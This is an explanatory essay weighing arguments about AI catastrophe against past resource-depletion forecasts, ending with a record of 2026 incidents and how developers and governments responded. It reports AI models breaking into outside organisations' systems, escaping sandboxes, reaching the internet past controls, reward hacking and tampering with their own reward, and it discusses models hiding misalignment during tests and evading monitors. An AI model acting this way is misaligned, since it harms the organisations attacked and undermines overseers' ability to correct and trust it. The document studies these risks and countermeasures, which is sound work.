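Assumptions about people's behaviour are clearest in the forecasts of capability and mostly unstated in the forecasts of catastrophe, although a catastrophe depends even more on how people respond. Shlegeris and Hubinger may have allowed for countermeasures in their numbers, but a reader cannot tell how much.

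McKenzie asks by what date Yudkowsky would admit he was wrong, and borrows the question from Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich. The question is fair because Yudkowsky avoids giving dates. He once said that children conceived in 2022 had "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten (in about 2028), but the phrase is too vague to test.

Numerical forecasts allow a partial answer. If the chance of disaster is 20 percent every year, the chance of getting through any single year is 80 percent, but the chance of getting through ten in a row is only about 11 percent. Ten years without disaster would therefore be strong evidence against that forecast, but they would barely count against Hubinger's figure of slightly above 10 percent for the decade, which implies a nearly 90 percent chance that no disaster occurs.

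## Whether the conditions for adaptation hold for AI

In the depletion cases, people adapted in time when they could see the danger, someone gained by acting, a remedy existed, they had long enough to use it, and they could correct their mistakes. All five conditions held for the metals, but most did not hold for the northern cod. Whether they hold for AI depends on the danger. Misuse means people use AI to do harm, such as by attacking a power grid. Loss of control means AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them.

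### The main positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that people lose control of it. Developers train a model by adjusting a huge set of numbers until it performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can read its goals in those numbers. According to the summary on Kris Yotam's wiki, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to favour systems that pursue goals competently, but not to let developers choose those goals, which makes a match with human values "vanishingly unlikely".

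*More Was Possible*, a critical review in Asterisk, restates the older form of the argument, in which an AI improves itself so fast that the values its makers tried to give it become unrecognisable. Even if the AI hated no one, keeping people alive would not be the most efficient way to achieve its goals. The argument concludes that the only safe course is not to build it. Since a halt would be an adaptive response, the title of the book under review is a conditional warning in the strict sense. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, thinks the argument leaves too much open to support so confident a conclusion.

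The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold nearly the opposite view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they class AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but stayed under human control. They mean "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. In the full essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reject "fast takeoff", the idea that AI could become vastly more capable in a very short time. They recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In a companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that nobody can foresee most of AI's effects, so policymakers need to be able to react quickly.

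*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they spread. This definition excludes retraining or withholding a dangerous model, although both are adaptive responses in the broader sense that applies to oil and metals.

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" sorts adaptations by the stage at which each one acts. If criminals use AI to write convincing fake emails, a company can avoid some attacks by hiding its employees' contact details. It can defend itself by training employees to recognise the emails, and it can limit the damage from a successful theft by keeping false documents among the real ones.

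Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, uses a similar idea in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The best models are expensive to train at first, but the cost of matching them falls quickly. She calls the delay before a dangerous ability becomes widely available an adaptation buffer, because people can use that time to prepare for what they know attackers will soon be able to do.

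### Whether people can see the danger

The price of a scarce metal rises even if nobody publicises the shortage. A misaligned AI system, one with goals its developers did not intend, might give no such warning. If it could tell it was being tested, it would have a reason to behave well until misbehaving was safe.

An example with invented numbers shows why this would matter. Suppose one model in ten is misaligned, and a misaligned model fails each test half the time. After a model passes five tests, the chance that it is misaligned falls from 10 percent to about 0.35 percent. But if misaligned models recognise every test and pass it, the chance stays at 10 percent however many tests the model passes.

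The reply is that real systems have shown their faults early. One chatbot threatened a *New York Times* reporter and another called itself "MechaHitler", and people noticed both at once. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same incidents to argue that developers lack control, because nobody could find the responsible line of code and fix it. The incidents are good evidence that developers can't yet reliably specify behaviour. They are also evidence that current failures are visible, though not of how many hidden ones people have missed.

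Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations will require a system to prove reliable on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. These trials would expose ordinary unreliability, but they would expose hidden goals only if the system sometimes acted on them while the stakes were low.

Bernardi and colleagues want governments and companies to collect warnings at every stage, through reports of the computing power used in large training runs, tests before release, data on how people use the models, and shared records of incidents. They point out that AI often contributes to harm indirectly, and that its role is much harder to trace than smoking's. If companies and ministries gradually hand decisions to AI, each handover may look sensible, and no single incident will reveal that people have lost effective control. Incident records could miss this loss even if no AI system ever deceived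 anyone, much as the cod trawlers' good catches misled scientists who had no reason to distrust them.

### Who gains by responding

The owner of a copper mine makes money when copper is scarce, and so does anyone who sells a substitute. A company that spends more on AI safety pays the full cost, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

Suppose an AI company is worth $200 billion, and $3 billion of extra testing would lower by one percentage point the chance of an accident that costs other people $5 trillion. The testing would save the public $50 billion on average. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so the testing would save it at most $2 billion on average, and skipping it is cheaper.

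Extinction would kill the owners of AI companies too, which ought to give them a strong reason to be careful. But they face the same problem cod fishers did. A company that expects its rivals to continue may conclude that if it stopped, it would lose the market and make no one safer.

Defenders of the normal-technology view can point to customers, reputation and the law as pressures on developers to fix faults. A business won't keep paying for an AI agent that deletes its files, so developers have a commercial reason to fix faults that customers notice. Courts can make companies pay for damage they cause. These pressures work best for frequent, visible and moderately expensive failures, and worst for a rare disaster that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue it.

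Governments can strengthen the incentives. Bernardi and colleagues recommend penalties for harmful uses, protection for whistleblowers, and outside scrutiny of developers. They also warn that some developers release models without safeguards, partly because safeguards can make the product worse. They add that when a model's weights (the trained numbers) are public, small teams can cheaply remove its safeguards.

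In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan object to making AI companies carry most of the burden of preventing misuse, because restricting what those companies release also takes useful tools away from everyone else. They prefer to pay defenders. Software companies already do this with bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws, so people get paid for work that benefits the public. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies can rarely afford bounties, so Kapoor and Narayanan want the scheme extended to them. They admit that the federal government has been slow to fund such measures.

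### The forecast that training text would run out

The remedy for a resource shortage was usually more supply or a substitute. AI developers have also faced a shortage, and their response shows how innovation differs for AI.

Language models learn mainly by predicting text, and for years developers trained each generation on more of it. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) asked when the largest training set would be as large as the entire stock of good text. They estimated that this stock, including books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and filtered web pages, was about 9 trillion words. The largest training set had 2 trillion words. Training sets were doubling about every 16 months, while the stock grew by 4 to 5 percent a year.

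Training does not use text up, since the next model can learn from the same books. The limit comes when developers want more text than people have written. A simplified version of the calculation is:

t = ln(S / D) / (g − h)

Here S is the stock, D is the largest training set, and g and h are their continuous growth rates, with g for the training set and h for the stock. With S/D at 4.5, g at 0.53 and h at 0.044, the largest training set would equal the stock about 3.1 years after October 2022, which agrees with the published forecast of "likely before 2026". For lower-quality text, the forecast was 2030 to 2050.

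Two years later, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) raised the estimate of usable public text to about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly 25 times the earlier figure. It projected that models would use all of this text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. According to Fortune (2024), the date moved because researchers had learned to make better use of the text they had and train on the same sources several times. The estimate grew partly in the way an oil reserve does when companies learn to extract more from the same field.

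As with minerals, a larger stock of text would last only slightly longer. Adding text from closed platforms such as Facebook and from private messages would raise the total to about 3 quadrillion tokens, but it would delay the limit by only a year and a half and would seriously harm privacy. Hiring people to write more would produce far too little text for the money. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

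Developers and governments responded in several other ways:

- They bought access. Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026) reports that about 79 percent of large news sites now block AI companies' crawlers. Reddit earns about $60 million a year from licensing its discussions, and News Corp has announced deals worth about $400 million.
- They had models rewrite existing pages. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes one such project that reached 6.3 trillion tokens, and cites research in which a mixture with about 30 percent synthetic text made training much faster.
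- They generated problems with checkable answers. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, a model can propose solutions in mathematics or programming, and a computer can keep the correct ones for training.
- They planned public collections. Chinese makes up only 1.3 percent of the world's web content, according to Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, and the government in Beijing plans national datasets by 2028.

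If developers train each model on synthetic text from the one before, rare information disappears and the writing becomes more uniform, a process called model collapse. Mixing in human writing reduces the problem. Some researchers are trying to train models without human writing, and *It's All Training* (2026) presents a recipe that uses only synthetic data.

It is harder to say whether the limit has arrived. The *International AI Safety Report* puts high-quality public text at only about 10 trillion tokens and says training sets are approaching this. But Meta had already trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so the estimate depends on what counts as high quality, just as an estimate of mineral reserves depends on what counts as profitable ore. The developers of several leading models also keep the size of their training sets secret.

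*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) still describes a "data wall", where performance levels off however long training continues. A Stanford panel also found in November 2026 that scaling was hitting limits, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford AI100 report*.

Even so, the first date has passed and AI has continued to improve. This is consistent with the 2022 forecast, which was only that growth might slow without new sources of data or much better use of existing ones. In the revised paper, Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers would probably overcome the shortage. Unlike many depletion forecasters, they had considered how people were likely to respond to it.

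Most of this fits Julian Simon's account of resources, because scarcity raised the price of text and people found substitutes. But farmers and miners who overcame a shortage reduced the danger that forecasters had warned about, whereas developers who overcome a shortage of text make AI more capable, which is what people who fear AI worry about. Past success against scarcity is therefore a reason to doubt that a lack of inputs will stop AI, but not evidence that more capable AI will be safe.

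### Whether defences improve as well

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that innovation also strengthens defenders. For years, programs called fuzzers have found software flaws on a scale no person can match, by feeding software huge numbers of unexpected inputs until something breaks. Attackers could download fuzzers freely, but defenders used them more effectively because they could test their own systems from the inside and repair what they found.

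Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and fifteen-year-olds brought down major shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to upset the balance between attackers and defenders again for a time, and they think hospitals and power grids are at real risk. Finding a flaw is easier than repairing it in thousands of neglected computers.

In biology, AI may give an attacker information, but the attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders, and governments can stockpile protective equipment and monitor diseases. These measures also help against attackers who never use AI.

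Loss of control requires another kind of defence, because the AI system itself may be working against people. Bernardi and colleagues suggest human approval for important decisions, strict audits, and research on supervising AI when people can't judge its work unaided. People may need other AI systems to do some of the checking. This could help if those systems are trustworthy, but it would deepen people's dependence on AI if they share the same faults. Fuzzers are only weak evidence here because they have no goals of their own.

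### Whether there is enough time

Copper users had decades to find new mines and materials, but AI's abilities change much faster. In 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues adopted the estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, it would grow 64-fold in the two years a government might spend passing a law. Longer tasks don't necessarily mean greater danger, but a rule written for one generation of AI could take effect several generations later.

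People who expect a sudden loss of control think the doubling time will shrink as AI takes over AI research. Their reasoning resembles that behind the doomsday equation, whose loop between population and technology broke when richer parents chose smaller families. Copying software doesn't depend on that choice, but a shortage of chips, electricity or useful experiments could still slow the loop.

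Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers must first turn a new method into a product, early users must then adopt it, and whole organisations must then change how they work. They see limits on the speed of every stage, and expect AI's large effects to take decades. The essay *AI is not normal technology* grants that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this shows AI will resemble earlier technologies.

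Kapoor and Narayanan limit the argument in their later essay. Slow adoption explains why AI has not yet caused mass unemployment, but it does not protect against misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Slow adoption may not restrain AI research either, since AI companies can use their own models as soon as they build them.

For misuse, Toner's buffer is the time available to adapt. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate, an ability that first costs $100 million to train would cost about $1 million after five years. The cost of matching GPT-3 fell at a similar or slightly faster pace. Training it cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for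 a tenth of the cost.

But attackers don't have to wait until they can afford to train a model, because a company may publish one. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that public models are at most a few months behind the best private ones. They use this short gap to argue that restrictions can achieve little, but the gap is also a problem for their own proposal, because few hospitals or electricity companies could rebuild their computer systems in a few months.

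Toner supports modest delays in releasing dangerous abilities, together with better forecasts, so that preparation can start earlier. She doubts that even this would be enough if progress became very fast and several threats arrived together. She also says her argument doesn't cover AI takeover, because people have long experience with criminals getting better tools but no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

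### Whether mistakes can be reversed

When tin or molybdenum became expensive, buyers paid too much for a few years and then the market recovered. Yudkowsky and Soares think that losing control of AI would allow no second attempt. When early rockets and bridges failed, the engineers survived and studied the wreckage. In Yudkowsky and Soares's view, AI engineers can practise only on systems too weak to defeat them, and then their methods have to work the first time on a system strong enough to defeat them.

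Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute that AI systems will go suddenly from weak to strong. If people extend a system's powers gradually and keep the means to withdraw them, its failures should be small enough to correct. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on a system becoming unstoppable before any smaller failure persuades people to take its powers away.

Bernardi and colleagues describe a slower route, in which companies, governments and armies come to rely on AI for important decisions because it appears to work better than people do. They suggest that government agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers, much as competition authorities act against companies that harm consumers. This works only while the agencies can recognise a bad decision and run the organisation without the AI. The longer people wait to act, the fewer of them may know how to do either. A slow loss of control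 could become difficult to reverse even if no AI system is superhuman and there is no sudden takeover.

Resource use can also cause irreversible damage, as it did with the cod, but on a smaller scale. Newfoundlanders could turn to crab or move to another province, whereas a worldwide loss of control over AI would leave nowhere unaffected.

### A hazard that can respond

Copper and oil in the ground do not react to people's searches or forecasts, although producers and speculators do respond to policy. An AI system with goals of its own might notice a countermeasure and work around it. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point with a comparison to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. A novice can't predict Stockfish's moves but can be sure of losing, and a plan that relies on it making a particular mistake is worthless.

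A milder version of this problem can arise even if no model tries to deceive its developers. Suppose developers train 100 versions of a model, 20 of them misaligned, and their tests catch 16 of these. Discarding those 16 leaves 4 misaligned versions among 84, so the share falls from 20 percent to about 5. This is an improvement, but the tests can't detect the 4 that remain, so repeating the same tests will find nothing. Insects became resistant to DDT through the same kind of selection.

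Human attackers also adapt, and computer security has dealt with them for decades without lasting success for either side, so a hazard that responds to countermeasures is familiar in the case of misuse. When the risk is loss of control, this ability to respond makes every other condition harder to meet, since a capable system could hide the signal, dissuade the people with a reason to act, and resist correction.

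| Condition | How it could fail for AI | Whether the failure rests on a disputed premise |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Models conceal their goals, or harm is too spread out to trace | Yes for concealed goals; much less for harm that is hard to trace |
| Incentive | Most of the harm falls on people outside the company | No; the dispute is over how far law and customers correct this |
| Remedy | Innovation strengthens AI faster than defences | Yes; both sides agree only that it strengthens AI |
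| Time | AI research accelerates itself | Yes for loss of control; for misuse, a short gap before abilities spread is widely accepted |
| Reversibility | AI becomes able to prevent correction | Yes for a sudden takeover; less for gradual dependence |
| A hazard that does not respond | AI systems work around countermeasures | Yes for strategic AI; no for human attackers |

Researchers can test some of the disputed premises before any disaster, such as whether AI is speeding up AI research and whether models behave differently when they appear to recognise a test. But nobody can safely test whether a superhuman system would defeat all human resistance. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* includes a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, titled "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". Besiroglu had also worked on the training-text forecast,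 which gave a date and a quantity that anyone could check. Unfalsifiability is a fair complaint about how to judge the argument, but a danger that nobody can test in advance may still be real.

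## How developers and governments have responded to AI hazards

In the summer of 2026, several companies found that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking ability. Nobody had told the systems to attack those targets. The damage was tiny compared with the catastrophes described in arguments about AI risk, but the incidents were a visible warning. The reactions to them are some of the best evidence so far of how quickly people adapt to AI hazards.

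Companies often found warning signs only when they looked for them. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,000 of its test runs and reported on 30 July that its Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations. Google did not disclose similar break-ins from May until September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

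### OpenAI's pauses

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI writes that immediately after the incident it stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks where they could execute code or reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models it planned to release. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

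OpenAI responded to a second hazard before the model involved had attacked anyone. On 7 August, it decided that Astra, then unreleased, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. It slowed Astra's development, possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to doing so because of cyber risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had first published the policy that required this in 2023, before it knew which model would trigger it.

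The delay was short. OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, and four days later, in *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), it confirmed the danger level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Some of the new safeguards are more lasting. Automated monitors now watch the models during training, and if staff can't rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the activity. The monitoring requires substantial ongoing computing power, roughly 20 percent of what the monitored work uses.

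The August repairs were incomplete. On 20 September, about three weeks after the large run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it told teams of AI agents to try to escape their sandboxes (isolated test environments). The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them out and onto the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no easy way for the agents to reach the internet while hidden from its monitors.

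Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in an earlier review, the research groups METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

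On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version, after its researchers raised safety concerns. Withholding a finished product costs more than delaying an experiment, because the company loses sales.

### Anthropic's pauses and its abandoned promise

Anthropic made some changes before any public incident. Its main worry was reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in training without doing the task. In February, the company discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work.

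The company had focused these efforts on its own systems and training, but the July incidents took place in test environments run by outside partners. Its reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the company told Axios in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of this training had resumed by 31 August. In mid-August, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two statements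 are compatible because the company paused particular environments while it kept developing the models.

Six months earlier, in February 2026, Anthropic had removed a stronger commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy. When it first published the policy in 2023, it had promised to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's safeguards. The policy had always allowed revisions, and Anthropic had warned in it that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This condition weakens the promise most during a race between developers, when the promise would be most useful.

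In November, Anthropic chose to delay pretraining, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January, which was similar to what it had promised. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Anthropic had decided that its next models needed better security and alignment than it then had, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems and said it would wait longer if its progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

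The effect of a delay depends on how fast the work is going. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a factor of 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, on the company's own index of test results. If Anthropic stopped all progress for six weeks and worked at 1.9 times the old rate for the other 46 weeks of a year, it would still make as much progress as it used to make in about 1.7 years. Delaying pretraining would stop much less progress than a complete six-week halt.

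*Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) points out that METR did its research while Amodei was calling for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He could reply that he was asking the whole industry to slow down, not Anthropic alone.

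### Tests of the technical fixes

A pause reduces risk only if developers use the time to make their systems safer. OpenAI tested whether it had done so by recreating the conditions behind the July attack. It took the hardest problems from the hacking test that its agents had been running and put them in a simulated environment, where a model could either work on the problem or attack the security systems around it. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to attack those systems in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra did not try in any.

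That is a large improvement on a known fault. But OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already understood, so Astra may have learned to avoid one kind of mistake without becoming more reliable elsewhere. A perfect score also does not rule out rare failures. If a model makes no attempt in n independent tests, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate of attempts is about 3/n. After 100 clean tests, that limit is about 3 percent, or 300 attempts in 10,000 similar tasks. Four weeks after publishing the result, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that it had to weigh the new model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour.

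To investigate one possible cause of such behaviour, Anthropic researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments in which reward hacking had happened or was possible. They then put it in simulated hacking scenarios, with another AI model simulating the computer systems. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated outside companies and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training did not go nearly as far, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

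The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that flawed training can cause dangerous behaviour. It doesn't show how much flawed training contributed to the July incidents, because ordinary training contains a smaller share of flawed environments and Anthropic says there are other causes. The public models' good results in simulation also don't guarantee good behaviour on the real internet. Anthropic conceded in its later study of the incidents that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added a test that gives the model a hacking task it can't solve within the rules.

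### Laws and voluntary agreements

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, long before these incidents, and the law entered into force in August 2024. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

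Yet in July 2026 the European Union postponed another part of the same law. Companies that use AI for high-risk purposes, such as choosing job applicants, now have until December 2027 instead of August 2026 to comply. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the deadline moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Supporters of the postponement argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. That is a reasonable excuse for each delay on its own, but it means that passing the law early did not ensure its protections would take effect on time.

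In the United States, states have done most of the regulating, as Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law requiring audits of AI developers, with the first audits due in 2028. At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The White House also agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

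*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for federal law to require risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators with employee-level access, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. It would also leave states free to set stricter rules in most areas. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, 30 November, calls for shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. So far, these are proposals from the companies that lawmakers would regulate.

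### Response times and the pace of AI

The table gives the main cases. Where the date on which someone first noticed a hazard is unclear, it uses the first public step.

| Hazard | Noticed | Response | Delay | Whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed training environments at Anthropic | February 2026 | Month-long freeze and new checks | About two months | The checks remained, but missed some flaws |
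| OpenAI's agents attack outside systems | July 2026 | Limits on code execution, then a two-week training pause | Immediate for the first limits | Training resumed; stronger monitoring remained |
| Claude models enter outside systems | July 2026 | Paused tests and riskier training environments | At most a few weeks | Mostly lifted by 31 August |
| Astra's hacking ability | 7 August 2026 | Slower development and more monitoring | None | Largest run restarted after three weeks |
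| OpenAI research model reaches the internet | 20 September 2026 | Training pause | None | 11 days |
| Unauthorised behaviour by GPT-6.1 Astra | By September 2026 | Release halted | Unclear | KTVU listed no later release by 30 November |
| Next Claude model too risky to train yet | By November 2026 | Pretraining delayed | None | Until at least January 2027 |
| Risks from AI in Europe | Draft law, April 2021 | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models | Over five years | In force; high-risk duties postponed |
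| Risks from AI in Illinois | Law signed, July 2026 | First audits in 2028 | About 18 months | Not yet started |
| AI agents' break-ins, as a US federal matter | July 2026 | White House accord | About ten weeks | Voluntary |

Developers responded within days or weeks, but binding rules took years. If the length of tasks that AI systems can handle doubles every four months, it would double 4.5 times, or grow about 23-fold, in the 18 months between Illinois passing its law and the first audits. If systems could handle a one-day task when the law passed, their successors could handle about 23 working days, roughly a month's work, when the audits began.

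At that rate, task length grows by about 27 percent during a six-week delay. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later models, during which task length grows by about 8 percent. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, long enough for task length to grow by about 41 to 67 percent.

Task length does not measure danger. Harmless programming can take a month, while guessing a weak password, as Google's model did in one of the May break-ins, can take seconds. The trend also may not hold. If the doubling time were 5.5 months, task length would grow about tenfold over 18 months instead of 23-fold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these abilities are getting harder to measure, which makes the trend harder to check. A law that is slow to take effect also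 need not be out of date when it does. If it requires auditors to examine whatever models a company has in 2028, it will cover systems that did not exist when the legislature voted.

### Two readings of the record

The record can be read as adaptation. Within about two months of the first disclosure, the two leading developers had interrupted training, rebuilt their test environments and admitted outside reviewers, and a president who opposed strict regulation had signed an accord on AI safety. Each incident also revealed weaknesses that engineers could repair before more capable models exploited them. Amodei adds that safety can give a company an advantage, because when recruits choose Anthropic for its safety practices, other companies have a reason to copy those practices. If he is right, companies have a stronger incentive to act than cod fishers had.

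These responses can also be read as late and short-lived. Most of the pauses followed break-ins, ended within weeks and depended on the company's own judgement that it had done enough. Both companies acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and UNN attributes the gap between his recommended wait and Anthropic's 14 days to pressure from investors and rivals. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, regards even Anthropic's standards as "woefully inadequate".

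Anthropic also decides when its own rules apply. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks the company has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The first reading is well supported for hazards that produce visible incidents, because people noticed the break-ins and changed how they worked. It is much less well supported for hazards that stay hidden until they are serious. Only a few responses came before any public harm: Anthropic's freeze in April, OpenAI's slowdown of Astra and the November delay in pretraining. The November delay is the most informative, because Anthropic stated a standard in advance and said it would wait longer if it fell short. In January, Anthropic will have to decide whether it has met that standard, while its competitors continue to train their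 models and its new shareholders wait for its next model.
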